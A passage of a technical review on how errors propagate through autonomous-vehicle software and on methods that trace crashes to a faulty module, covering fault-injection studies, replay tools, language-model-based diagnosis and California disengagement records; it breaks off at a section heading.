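If most errors disappear, random injection is a slow way to find the dangerous ones. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues showed this on NVIDIA's DriveAV and an early version of Apollo in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They counted a hazard when the car came within a meter of an object in its path or drifted 0.8 meters from the center of its lane.

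In an experiment on DriveAV, researchers flipped random bits in the GPU 2,400 times. About 1.9% of the flips changed the driving commands, but none of these changes caused a hazard. Another 7.35% made the software crash or freeze, which a backup system could at least detect.

Corrupting a randomly chosen module output in a single frame caused no hazards either, but random errors lasting 10 to 100 frames reduced the safety margin. In Apollo, the largest drift from the lane center grew from 0.34 to 0.7 meters, just short of the limit.

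The researchers then looked for moments when one bad frame would be enough. They defined the car's safety margin as

δ = distance to the nearest object − stopping distance.

An error is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. In one example, another car changes lanes and cuts the margin from 20 meters to 2. If an error then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, the car can no longer stop in time. The same error a few seconds earlier would probably have been harmless.

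To avoid simulating every possible error, the researchers built a Bayesian network, a statistical model that represents how each variable in the stack depends on others. They trained it on simulated drives with and without errors. For any proposed error, the network estimates the car's speed and direction one step later, and the researchers use those estimates to calculate the new stopping distance.

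One driving scenario had 98,400 possible errors (41 types in each of 2,400 frames), and simulating them all would have taken 615 days. Across three Apollo scenarios, the model picked out 561 errors as critical in less than four hours. The researchers simulated these in another 54 hours, and 460 caused a hazard. Including that simulation time, the method was more than 250 times as fast as simulating every error in a single scenario.

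Of the errors the model selected, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, but that percentage is the success rate of the search. The three scenarios allowed about 295,000 errors, so about one in 640 is known to cause a hazard. The true share could be higher, since the model may have missed some.

All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 frames. These were typically moments when a pedestrian first entered the car's model of its surroundings, the car began to brake, or it took a turn with no vehicle ahead to follow. An average over random moments is therefore a poor guide to what the same error would do at one of these moments.

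The errors that the model selected also fit the pattern in Autoware. It often selected the throttle command (24% of the critical errors) or the object class after the software had combined its sensor data (15%). It never selected the object class from the camera alone, where the software could still correct an error.

These results depend on how quickly new data replaces an error. The experiment ran at 7.5 frames per second, so a single bad frame lasted 0.13 seconds. Jha and colleagues note that a brief error has much less time to reach the steering or brakes in production systems running at 60 to 100 cycles per second.

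### How one error raises the rate of others

An upstream error may make downstream errors more likely for a while rather than cause one immediately. *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) models this with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events.

Suppose the detector normally misses objects at a rate λ₀, and the camera produces bad images at times t₁, t₂ and so on. The rate of missed detections at time t is then

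λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ M ω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum includes every bad image before time t. M is the average number of extra missed detections that one bad image causes, and ω controls how quickly its effect fades.

In their numerical example, λ₀ is 3, M is 1 and ω is 2. One bad image raises the rate from 3 to 5. The rate falls to about 3.7 after half a time unit and keeps falling toward 3. Over the whole period, the bad image causes one extra missed detection on average.

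The researchers tested the model with Autoware in the CARLA simulator. The framework allows faults at any stage, but in this test the researchers injected them only at the camera and counted missed detections at the next stage. Some images were distorted, as if by raindrops on the lens. Others were noisy or damaged, as if the image sensor were wearing out. Damaged images caused the most missed detections and distorted images the fewest.

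They fitted the model to the first nine time units of each run and predicted the number of missed detections in the tenth. Its average error was lower than that of a constant-rate model by 15% for distorted images, 54% for noisy ones and 34% for damaged ones. The comparison isn't very demanding, because a model that doesn't account for bad images will do badly when there are many of them.

M is useful because it describes a single handover and can exceed 1 when one upstream error causes several downstream. However, the formula has no term for the driving situation, and the experiment measured nothing beyond missed detections, so it can't show how many of them would have led to a crash.

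### When a good score hides a dangerous error

Developers usually judge a detector by how closely its output matches the real scene. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for outputs that score well but still make the car crash. The search used the common nuScenes detection score, which combines the number of objects found with errors in properties such as position and orientation. A perfect output scores 1.

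The method starts with a large error and makes it smaller. It removes one vehicle from the perception output for an entire simulated drive. If this causes a collision, the method finds the shortest removal that still causes one. It then restores some of the missing detections, adds small errors in position and orientation, and keeps a change if the score rises and the car still crashes.

In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the final version of the output contained one missed detection out of 390, with average errors of 6 centimeters in position and about 2 degrees in orientation. It scored 0.98, yet the car crashed. Most of the errors found scored higher than 99% of the real detector's outputs on a held-out set of recorded drives.

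Such small errors can matter because of the order in which they occur. In some cases the search moved a vehicle's position a little further in each frame, which misled the tracker. An average position error doesn't distinguish this pattern from harmless jitter.

Some scenarios were less fragile. When the car only had to follow another vehicle in its lane, the best-scoring crash required 148 missed detections out of 475 and scored only 0.81.

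#### Which errors change the planner's choice

*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) explains mathematically why such scores can mislead. It considers a planner that gives each possible action a utility, a number that is higher for better outcomes, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the planner is choosing between actions a and b. Let p(s) be the true probability that the world is in state s, and q(s) the probability according to perception. The planner's preference for a over b is

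Σ q(s) × [U(s, a) − U(s, b)].

With perfect perception, p(s) would replace q(s). Subtracting one sum from the other gives the change that the perception error causes:

Σ [q(s) − p(s)] × [U(s, a) − U(s, b)].

The first bracket is the perception error, and the second is the difference in utility between the actions. If we treat both as vectors, the sum is their inner product. We can split any perception error into a part parallel to the utility difference and a part perpendicular to it. Only the parallel part changes the preference. Li and Yang call this part the planning-critical error and the perpendicular part the planning-invariant error.

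In their example, a car 2 meters wide drives along the middle of a road 6 meters wide, with a traffic cone somewhere ahead. The car can drive on or brake hard. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the car hits the cone and 0 otherwise, while braking hard always has a utility of −5. The table adds a third case to their two. Positions run from −3 meters at one edge of the road to 3 meters at the other.

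| Perceived position of the cone | Drive on | Brake hard | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 to −2 m (correct) | 0 | −5 | Drive on |
| −1 to 0 m | −10 | −5 | Brake hard |
| 2 to 3 m | 0 | −5 | Drive on |

A 2-meter error puts the cone in the car's path and causes needless hard braking. The preference for driving on changes from +5 to −5. A 5-meter error puts the cone on the other side of the road, where it is as harmless as in its true position, so the preference doesn't change. A score based on distance would rate the 5-meter error as worse.

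A planning-critical error doesn't always change the decision. If hard braking had a utility of −12, the 2-meter error would reduce the preference for driving on from 12 to 2, and the car would still drive on. A planning-critical error can also strengthen the preference for the right action.

For a full planner, Li and Yang compare the best action with every alternative the planner considered and take the largest drop in preference as their score. In one test, a car that needed about 30 meters to stop failed to detect a stationary obstacle ahead. Unexpectedly, the score was worst with the obstacle 30 meters away. At 20 or 25 meters, the car would have crashed even if it had detected the obstacle, so the missed detection made less difference.

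They also followed a detector through 15 rounds of training. Its nuScenes score tended to keep rising, but its result on their own score hardly improved after the seventh round. Further training improved the detector at its own task without much benefit to the planner.

Ten human drivers judged which error was worse in 258 pairs of driving scenes with real perception errors. When Li and Yang's score disagreed with the nuScenes score, the drivers sided with Li and Yang's 82% of the time. However, Li and Yang's score depends on the planner's utilities, so it will undervalue the danger to a cyclist if the planner does, and engineers can't compare results from two different planners.

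### Prediction with real tracks

Prediction modules often score well because their inputs are unrealistically clean. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), benchmarks typically use curated perception data, and models trained on it often perform poorly on real perception outputs.

*Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) replaced perfect tracks with the output of a real tracker, and the accuracy of two prediction models fell only slightly. But the forecasts became visibly worse in crowded scenes where the tracker confused the identities of objects. A model that didn't use tracks performed best in difficult scenes.

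A small average loss may therefore hide larger losses where good forecasts matter most. *HiMAP* (2026) reports that most trackers score below 72% on IDF1, a measure of how consistently they keep objects' identities, yet nearly all forecasting methods still assume reliable tracking.

Prediction tests become less reliable when the inputs come from a real detector. The evaluator has to match each forecast to a real object before measuring the forecast's error, and a wrong or missing detection can change that match, so the prediction score partly measures the detector's performance.

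The results also depend on how failure is defined. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) describes a stress test of a detector, a tracker and a prediction module connected in a chain. The test found many likely failures in both tracking and prediction. For prediction, it counted a failure only when the forecast for a vehicle ended more than 15 meters from its true position. That threshold catches a car that turns when it was forecast to go straight, but misses the one- or two-meter errors that matter for pedestrians.

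Da Silva Martins et al. (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, give the prediction module the tracker's uncertainty along with its positions, so the module can rely less on doubtful observations. The simpler handovers described earlier discard this uncertainty.

### The missing error rate

Injecting errors into one module can help engineers estimate how likely an error is to spread to other modules, but not how often errors occur, because the researchers choose that rate. Nascimento and colleagues, for example, used probabilities from 1% to 50% to cover both rare and frequent errors, not to match how often real perception fails.

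The estimated failure rate depends on how often single-frame errors are assumed to occur. Suppose one in 640 such errors causes a hazard, as in the three Apollo scenarios, and the software runs at 7.5 frames per second. If one frame in a million contains an error, the car will have a hazard about every 24,000 hours. With the same injection results, the interval is about 24 million hours if only one frame in a billion contains an error.

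One way to get more realistic error rates is to study a real detector's mistakes. Sadeghi and colleagues fitted a statistical error model to a detector's output on recorded drives. Before searching for dangerous errors, they drew 100 random samples from this model in each scenario and adjusted the driving software until none caused a collision. At 95% confidence, 100 runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 3%.

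The dangerous errors the researchers later found were not especially unlikely under the same model, but they were isolated, and small random changes often prevented the collision. To calculate how often such errors would occur, the researchers would have to add up the probability of every dangerous output, which isn't feasible. They conclude they can't show whether the total is above or below a given safety threshold.

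An error model also describes only the conditions in its data. The intersection study injected only one type of error per run, and Jha and colleagues' search corrupted only one output in one frame. Experiments like these can miss failures that need two errors, and they can't show how often a common cause such as glare produces both.

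## Methods that trace a simulated or recorded failure to a module

Injection experiments start with a known error and look for the failures it causes. After a crash, engineers start with the failure and a recording of the messages between modules, if they have one, and try to attribute the failure to the module whose error explains it. They can easily pick the wrong module if they check every module's output and blame the first one that looks wrong.

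### Why the first suspicious module may not be the cause

Engineers might flag any detected position that is off by more than half a meter and any forecast that is off by more than one meter. The 0.2-meter position error that grew to 1.2 meters in the earlier forecasting example would pass the first check and fail the second. They would then blame the prediction module, even though it correctly processed the positions it received. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) explain in *SETA* that checks on a module are never complete, so a subtle upstream error can pass them and still make a later module fail.

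Stricter checks don't show which module caused a failure. If engineers flagged every position error above 0.1 meters, they would find one in almost every recording, including every drive in which later modules masked the error.

Not every odd output starts a cascade. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, distinguish a source fault from a propagated effect, a compensatory response and an incidental anomaly. Sudden hard braking, for example, may be the planner's correct response to a pedestrian whom the detector reported too late. A misread traffic light on a side street may be a real error that did not contribute to the crash. To tell these cases apart, engineers need evidence of whether the crash depended on the error.

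### Counterfactual replay

The most direct evidence that a module caused a crash comes from rerunning the scenario without that module's error. Wan and colleagues built a tool that does this for Apollo in simulation. It replaces a suspect message with an ideal one instead of deleting it, because the next module needs an input.

The simulator can supply most of these ideal outputs. Its data include the position of every object, the path each object will take and the position of the car, which are the ideal outputs of perception, prediction and localization respectively. For control, the simulator moves the car exactly along the planned trajectory. Planning has no ideal substitute because nobody has a perfect planner.

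The tool therefore tests planning by elimination. It gives the planner ideal inputs, has the simulated car follow the plan exactly, and reruns the scenario. If the crash still happens, the tool attributes it to planning. Otherwise, it restores the original modules and replaces perception, prediction, control and localization one at a time, in that order. It stops at the first replacement that prevents the crash.

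Testing perception before prediction keeps the tool from attributing crashes to prediction when they began in perception. The ideal forecast comes from the simulator, so it is correct even when perception is wrong, and substituting it for the prediction module's output would prevent many of those crashes. But if a small perception error and an oversensitive prediction module cause a crash together, correcting either one prevents it, and the tool attributes the crash to perception only because it tests perception first.

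Testing the planner by elimination has a similar weakness. If the planner avoids the crash when given perfect inputs, the tool rules it out as the cause, even though a planner that works only with perfect inputs may be the module to repair. If the planner crashes even with perfect inputs, the tool stops there and misses any perception error that was also sufficient to cause the crash.

#### Finding one message

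A module that runs 10 times a second produces 600 to 1,200 outputs in a typical test of one or two minutes, so identifying the module still leaves many outputs to search. The tool narrows the search to one message.

For every module except planning, the tool looks for the last message at which a correction would still have helped. Suppose the detector misses a parked truck for 30 seconds, or 300 messages. If correcting everything from message 240 onward prevents the collision, but starting at message 241 leaves too little room to brake, the tool reports message 240. It finds this message by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about nine reruns instead of 300. The detector's error began much earlier, but misses at long range are common and usually harmless, so Wan and colleagues consider the last useful moment the best place for a developer to look.

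For planning, the tool does the opposite and reports the first plan that breaks a driving rule. Once the car is closer to an obstacle than its braking distance, no plan can avoid a collision, so late planning messages all look bad.

Reruns are never identical, so message 240 in one run may not correspond to message 240 in the next. The tool instead matches messages by the car's position, velocity and acceleration, each rounded to a fixed step. If the step for position is 0.2 meters, messages sent at (3.0, 1.0) and (3.1, 1.05) fall into the same group.

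#### How well it worked

Wan and colleagues tested the tool on eight real bugs. They rebuilt six after searching 9,711 of Apollo's public code changes and took two from earlier research. The tool identified the right component and the right message every time. However, seven of the bugs were in planning, so always answering "planning" would have given the right component for those seven. Only the eighth, a perception bug, tested the rest of the procedure.

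The injected faults are a better test because they cover all five components. The tool again identified the right component every time. It picked the wrong message only once, for a control fault, and was off by less than a second. The researchers put each fault in a single component and made sure it caused a collision, so these cases were probably simpler than real ones.

The planning bugs each took less than four minutes, and the perception bug took 17. The researchers estimate that an experienced person often needs half a day or more to understand one recording.

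In one case, the researchers traced the failure further, to the code. The car had stopped in front of two obstacles completely outside its lane. They compared the lines of code run in the bad planning step with those run in a similar successful one. Of about 400,000 lines, 53 had run only in the failure, including the check for whether the car had room to pass. The cause was a fixed setting for the sideways distance to obstacles.

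The tool assumes that only one component is at fault. Wan and colleagues argue that two independent faults would almost never coincide, but a common cause such as glare could make two components fail at once.

### Changing the scene, then the software

In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) make small changes to the scene until the car drives through safely, rather than using ideal outputs to avoid the crash. They then compare the safe run with the one that crashed.

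In one of their examples, a car stopped without warning in the middle of a roundabout. It was running LAV, an open-source stack that won a 2021 driving competition in the CARLA simulator. LAV uses a neural network to estimate from camera images the probability that the car should brake, and it brakes if that probability exceeds 0.1. A red truck ahead shared some features with a red traffic light, and the probability rose to about 0.2.

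ROCAS rebuilds the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and other road users. It then searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident, starting with objects close to the car and in front of it. In the roundabout, removing the truck prevented the accident. The search penalizes changes that alter how the traffic moves, because otherwise it could prevent most accidents by making every other vehicle stand still.

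The two runs are now almost the same, except that one ends in an accident. The next step compares their messages. Two single values score 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, and a group of values gets the average score of its parts. Suppose a planning message contains a lane number and a path of four points, each treated as one value. If only one point differs, the path scores 1/4 and the whole message scores

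(0 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.125.

Even runs with the same setup differ somewhat, so ROCAS uses the first few seconds to set a noise level for each type of message. It looks for the moment when the difference jumps above that level. It then works upstream from the control commands, following a link only if the upstream jump came at most three seconds before the downstream one, and selects the module with the earliest jump.

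Finally, ROCAS returns to the original scene and changes that module's settings until the accident disappears. The car must behave as before until it reaches the accident site, which rules out fixes such as keeping it parked. Raising LAV's braking threshold prevented the stop in the roundabout, while raising its maximum speed did not.

Comparing messages makes this last step practical. Apollo has 1,114 settings, of which 222 belong to planning. When the researchers searched all modules at once, they found no answer within 12 hours.

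#### What a changed setting proves

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types and found a responsible setting for 10 of the types. The other two involved missing features. For instance, Apollo had no way to avoid being hit from the side by another vehicle while stationary. Three types of Apollo accident make up 116 of the 144 cases, so the sample is less varied than the number of types suggests.

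When a car stopped despite having enough space to pass between two stationary vehicles, ROCAS found the same sideways-distance setting as Wan and colleagues did. Reducing it from 0.6 to 0.2 let the car through.

ROCAS still selects the earliest module that deviates, but it measures deviation against a nearly identical run instead of a fixed limit. It may therefore catch errors too small to exceed such a limit, provided they exceed the noise. The three-second window is more of a problem, because ROCAS could drop the link to an error that takes effect late, such as the mislabeling of a waiting pedestrian as a traffic cone.

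Changing a setting can also prevent an accident that the setting didn't cause. In another case, LAV stopped for a traffic light that applied to a different road. ROCAS again picked the braking threshold and raised it from 0.1 to 0.9. That prevents the needless stop, but the network still misreads the light, and the car might now ignore some red lights that do apply to it. The researchers checked their changes on 200 further runs, in which the cars completed more missions than before. But those runs were slight variations on the original accidents, so they are a weak test of how the car would behave at an ordinary junction. Feng and colleagues present the method as a way to tune settings and leave the repair to developers.

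### Using the rest of the recording as the truth

Both of these methods have to rerun the accident, but *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) uses only the recording. The later part of a recording shows what the other road users did, so it can be used to check earlier forecasts. If the software predicted at second 3 that a car would turn right, the positions recorded at seconds 4 and 5 show whether it did.

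ACAV first cuts parts of the recording that are unlikely to matter, such as stretches with no junction or other vehicle nearby. In tests, this step removed 62% of the frames before the accident and kept 94% of the critical ones. ACAV then uses rules based on California's traffic laws and driver handbook to find risky moments, such as a decision to overtake at an intersection.

To analyze a given moment, ACAV plots the planned distance along the car's path against time. Another vehicle that crosses the path appears as a rectangle, because it blocks a stretch of road for a period of time. The plan is safe if its curve doesn't touch any rectangle.

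Suppose the car plans to continue at 10 meters per second, and another vehicle will block the road between 20 and 25 meters ahead. The software predicts that the vehicle will be there 4 to 5 seconds from now, when the car will already be past. In the recording, the vehicle arrives after 2 seconds and leaves after 3. The plan avoids the vehicle's predicted path but conflicts with its recorded one, so ACAV attributes the danger to the forecast. If the plan had also conflicted with the predicted path, the planner would have been at fault.

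The full procedure asks five questions in order:

1. Did the prediction module mark the other vehicle as one to ignore?
2. Did it predict the wrong path for it?
3. Did the planner make a bad decision, such as overtaking at a junction?
4. Did it choose an unsafe speed?
5. Did the car fail to follow a safe plan, for example because it skidded?

ACAV checks modules in the order that errors pass through them, so it does not attribute a failure to the planner when the forecast was wrong. In one recording, Apollo overtook a car at an intersection because it had mispredicted another car's path. By the time it predicted that path correctly, it was traveling at 39 km/h and had less than 14 meters left, so its correct decision to yield came too late.

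#### More than one cause per crash

Sun and colleagues ran ACAV on 110 recordings of simulated Apollo accidents and found at least one causal event in 103 of them.

| Causal event | Times found |
| --- | --- |
| Vehicle wrongly marked as one to ignore | 26 |
| Wrong path predicted | 51 |
| Bad driving decision | 17 |
| Unsafe speed planned | 67 |
| Car did not follow its plan | 103 |

The counts add up to 264, or about two and a half per explained accident, so ACAV often gives a list instead of a single module. The last row equals the number of explained accidents, so the car apparently failed to follow its plan in every one of them, and that finding can't help distinguish one accident from another.

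In a second test, the researchers put known faults into Apollo and collected 1,206 accidents. ACAV identified the right causal events in 96% of the accidents caused by prediction faults and 86% of those caused by planning faults. These are good results for a method that never reruns anything, but the percentages don't show how often ACAV also listed modules that were working properly.

None of the five questions concerns perception. ACAV uses the perception module's recorded positions as ground truth, so if the detector never reported a pedestrian, the recording has no later positions to compare with. When Sun and colleagues applied ACAV to Autoware, the messages lacked two of the fields it uses, so it could not check for wrongly ignored vehicles or bad driving decisions.

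### Testing hypotheses with language models

A human investigator would form a theory about the failure, look for evidence against it and try another theory if the evidence contradicted the first. In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues automated this process with HINT, a tool that uses language models.

HINT first converts the recording into a form a language model can use. It puts the messages of all modules on one timeline and marks the interval in which the car broke a formal rule, such as keeping a minimum distance. It also draws the scene from above on a map, and a model that can read images describes the scene in text.

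Another model lists possible causes and picks the most promising one. A prepared script for each kind of hypothesis retrieves the relevant evidence. The model then checks whether the module's output follows from its inputs, is consistent with what later modules did and is plausible given the map. It uses these checks to classify the oddity as a source fault, a propagated effect, a reaction or unrelated. It rejects or refines the hypothesis and repeats until it has a specific answer.

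In one real Apollo bug, the car stayed behind an almost stationary vehicle when it had room to overtake. The failure appeared in the planner, but the planner was reacting reasonably to a forecast that the other vehicle would get in the way. The forecast was wrong because a filter in the prediction module had deleted the correct candidate path.

HINT named the right module for eight of the nine real bugs (88.9%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to almost 100%. Five of the nine bugs were in planning, so always answering "planning" would have scored 56%. Without the description of the scene, HINT got only three right, and half of its attempts ran out of time.

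Zheng and colleagues also compared HINT with ACAV and with a simple check of each module's output, modeled on MoDitector. HINT was more accurate than either, on both the real bugs and 63 injected faults. ACAV did fairly well on collisions but poorly on broken traffic rules and unfinished trips, which it was not designed to handle. The simple check often misidentified propagated errors as the source. HINT's mistakes were mostly confusions between neighboring modules, especially in cascades where an upstream fault first became visible in planning or control.

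The benchmark also contained no perception faults and no failures that came more than five seconds after the faulty behavior. Like Wan and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues assume one dominant faulty module.

#### From module to code

In January 2026, *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* reported that no automated tool could find the lines of code responsible for a failure. HINT can narrow the search to a few classes, which are units of code that group related functions. Within the suspected module, it reconstructs what each step should do from the design documents, separately works out what the step does from the code, and looks for differences. Given only the failure, it ranked the faulty class among its top five candidates for seven of the nine real bugs.

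### Starting from a ticket and one recording

Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues tested a related approach on Volvo's driverless mining trucks in November 2026 (*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, 2026). They trace failures to support the safety case, which they say stays valid only if engineers find the root cause of every failure in testing or operation.

An investigation of this kind often begins with a short ticket about, for example, a truck that stopped unexpectedly. The time on the ticket may be off by several minutes, and its writer may have added a mistaken theory. The other evidence is the source code and a recording of several gigabytes. The method doesn't need a simulator or a second run.

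The workflow first separates the reporter's observations from their theory of the cause. It searches the logs for the last moment of normal operation and the first error, then builds a timeline of the events around them. Several language-model analysts study this timeline independently. One builds a fault tree, which breaks the failure down into conditions that could have produced it. Another looks for unusual explanations, and a third follows messages through the code. Only the analyst assigned to test the reporter's theory sees it. The workflow then merges similar hypotheses and ranks them, giving more weight to those that several analysts reached separately.

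In one incident, an error cascaded backward through the stack. A truck briefly exceeded a reduced speed limit. Above a certain speed, the software switched off its search for terrain the truck must not drive on, so the edge of a ramp disappeared from its data. In some repeated runs, the truck drove onto the edge. The reporter had noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. A single language-model agent, used for comparison, followed the same theory and looked for the defect in the braking. The fix was in the rule that switched off the search. Only one of the workflow's analysts found this, and the correct hypothesis ranked third because no other analyst agreed.

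#### Finding the code is easier than explaining the failure

The workflow included the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 of 12 past incidents, compared with 8 for the single agent. The workflow cost about nine times as much, with a median of $8.69 per incident. Seegers and colleagues point out that a gap of two cases could be due to chance.

Two engineers from the development team also judged whether any of the top three hypotheses identified the real defect. Both knew the actual fix, but one accepted a hypothesis in nine cases and the other in four. In three cases the workflow identified the right file or module, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. So a high score for locating code doesn't mean that the method explained the cascade correctly, and even experts may disagree about whether an explanation is right.

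The workflow can also miss the cause of a failure, for the same reason that the first suspicious module is an unreliable guide to it. The timeline consists mainly of unusual events, so it may omit a cause that leaves no visible anomaly, such as a value that is wrong but within its normal range.

### Counting deviations over many runs

The methods described so far explain one failure at a time. SETA, by Chowdhury and D'Souza, looks for the component that contributes most to failures over many runs. It runs the system on an image and again on an altered copy, for example with added fog, and checks whether each component's output stayed consistent, so it doesn't require the correct output.

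Let Zᵢ be 1 if component i deviates in a run and 0 if it doesn't, and let F be 1 if the system fails. The failure contribution of component i is

FCᵢ = Σ ZᵢF / Σ F,

where both sums cover all runs. This is the share of failed runs in which the component deviated. Dividing by the total for all n components gives its attribution score:

αᵢ = FCᵢ / (FC₁ + FC₂ + … + FCₙ).

The following invented table applies this to a small driving stack.

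| Run | Detector | Prediction | Planner | Collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | No |
| 2 | Deviates | Consistent | Consistent | No |
| 3 | Deviates | Consistent | Consistent | No |
| 4 | Deviates | Deviates | Consistent | No |
| 5 | Deviates | Deviates | Deviates | Yes |
| 6 | Consistent | Deviates | Deviates | Yes |

In SETA, the system fails whenever at least one component deviates, so runs 2 to 6 all count as failures. The detector deviated in four of these five runs, prediction in three and the planner in two, so their failure contributions are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing each by the total of 1.8 gives attribution scores of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, which makes the detector look like the main problem.

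If we count only collisions as failures, the detector deviated in one of the two failures, while prediction and the planner deviated in both. The scores change to 0.2 for the detector and 0.4 each for prediction and the planner, which puts the detector last. Later modules had masked most of the detector's errors, but SETA's definition of failure includes them.

The definition also makes the formula less informative than it looks. A component can't deviate without the system "failing", so restricting the count to failed runs leaves out no deviations. The attribution score is simply each component's share of all deviations, here 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. Testing the components separately and counting their errors would give the same answer. (The published algorithm adds a point when a component runs on only one of the two images, but this doesn't connect the score to collisions either.)

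The score also doesn't show where a cascade began. In run 5, the detector's deviation may have caused the other two, yet each module gets the same credit. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their attribution is correlational, not causal.

#### What the tests of SETA covered

SETA was tested on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, a set of image classifiers, and software that reads text in photographs. None of these is a driving stack with prediction and planning. The image classifiers run in parallel, so errors can't pass between them. Errors can pass between modules in the railway system, where an object detector sends its output to classifiers that read signs and signals.

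Its detector check can pass an output even when fog makes the detector lose a pedestrian. The check requires the objects found in the foggy image to be a subset of those found in the clear one, with matching boxes and labels, and the remaining objects are still a subset when one is lost.

The published scores for the railway system are also puzzling because they don't fit the paper's definition of attribution scores. For each type of image damage, the scores of all components should add up to 1, but they add up to about 0.10 for one type of noise, 0.85 for fog and 1.05 for changed brightness. The numbers may be unnormalized rates.

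SETA estimated the image classifiers' accuracy to within two percentage points. Chowdhury and D'Souza used the estimates to identify a custom network as the weakest of the three, although another was slightly less accurate by their own figures, at 79.84% against the custom network's 80.00%.

### Which methods could work after a real crash

The methods differ mainly in how they establish what should have happened, and in whether they need to run the software again.

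| Method | New runs | Standard of comparison | Access to the software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan and colleagues | Yes | Ideal outputs from the simulator | Messages |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes, many | A similar run without the accident | Messages and settings |
| Sun and colleagues | No | Later part of the recording | Messages |
| Zheng and colleagues | No | Consistency with the scene and other modules | Messages; code and design documents to go further |
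| Seegers and colleagues | No | Consistency with the timeline and the code | Messages and code |
| Chowdhury and D'Souza | Yes, many | Output for the unaltered input | Component outputs |

All of these methods need intermediate outputs from the driving stack, so they are of little use for an end-to-end network. ROCAS could still find the object that triggered an accident, but it could not identify a responsible module.

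SETA is unsuitable for investigating a single crash because it describes how components behave over many tests. The replay methods could work if engineers rebuilt the crash in a simulator. They would have to establish everyone's actual positions, and the simulation would have to reproduce the original error. If the detector missed a pedestrian because of glare on a wet road, the simulated camera images might not have the same effect. The crash would then not occur in the simulation, even with no module corrected. Feng and colleagues used simulated accidents because companies rarely release data from real ones and physical experiments are expensive, so they did not test reconstructing a real crash.

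The methods that use only a recording are easier to apply. ACAV could analyze a real collision as long as the car had tracked the other vehicle. HINT would need another source for the parts of the scene it currently takes from the simulator. The workflow for mining trucks is the closest to practical use, since it was designed for the tickets and recordings that a company already has. However, its own engineers couldn't agree on the hypotheses it produces.

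Engineers could combine the two kinds of method. Seegers and colleagues suggest testing each hypothesis in a simulated scenario. If the simulation reproduced the crash, and correcting the suspected module then prevented it, they would have much better evidence for a safety case than a ranked list of hypotheses.

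## What fleet records show: disengagements, bug reports, crash data and recalls

Companies rarely release the recordings needed to trace errors through the software. Regulators and outside researchers therefore work mostly from records of disengagements, bugs, crashes and recalls, which were written for other purposes.

| Record | Who writes it | Does it name a module? | Main bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
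| Disengagement report | The company, partly from test drivers' notes | Sometimes, in free text | Depends on when drivers choose to take over |
| Bug report and fix | Programmers | Yes, the one they changed | Shows where the repair went, which may not be where the error began |
| Crash report | The company | No | Leaves out every error that didn't end in a crash |
| Recall filing | The company | Rarely | Covers only behavior that the company has accepted as a defect |

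### Disengagement reports

Until 2026, companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly list of disengagements. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) quotes the state's definition, which covers a switch to manual driving because the technology has failed or because the test driver has to take over for safety. Each list gave the vehicle, date, place and a description of the cause for each disengagement, along with the miles each car had driven, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021).

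The DMV set no categories for the cause, so researchers sorted the companies' descriptions in different ways, as *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) points out. In an early large attempt, *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee and colleagues used text-analysis software to match the descriptions of 5,328 disengagements to types of fault. The disengagements came from 144 cars that had driven about 1.1 million miles. The researchers attributed 64% of them to the machine-learning systems for perception and for decision and control. Those systems make up most of a driving stack, so the figure does little to narrow down the cause.

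Later studies used overlapping categories. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarizes one study that lists planning errors alongside environmental factors, and another that lists system failure alongside surrounding vehicles. If rain hides a pedestrian from the detector and the planner then brakes too late, one analyst could file the event under "environment" and another under "planning".

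The description of a disengagement also depends on whether the driver or the software started it. In a sample of reports from 2014 to 2016 by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drivers started about half of the disengagements and the software started the rest. In a later study of California data, people started only 25%. A test driver sees how the car moves but not the messages between its modules. If the car heads for a pedestrian without slowing, the driver may write "did not yield", which sounds like a planning error even if the detector missed the pedestrian. The software can report a frozen program or a sensor that has stopped sending data, but not a pedestrian it never detected.

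Test drivers' habits also affect disengagement rates. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the lowest rate any company achieved fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. The rate may fall because drivers come to trust the car, even if the software hasn't changed. If a driver waits a second longer before taking over, later modules have another second to mask the error, and there may then be no disengagement to report.

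An early takeover cuts the cascade short, so nobody learns whether the error would have caused a collision. Waymo addressed this by simulating what would have happened without the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles and includes both real and simulated contacts. Because the simulation removes the driver's correction but keeps the software's errors, it gives a better estimate of how often the whole car fails. It doesn't show which module erred.

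### What California asks for now

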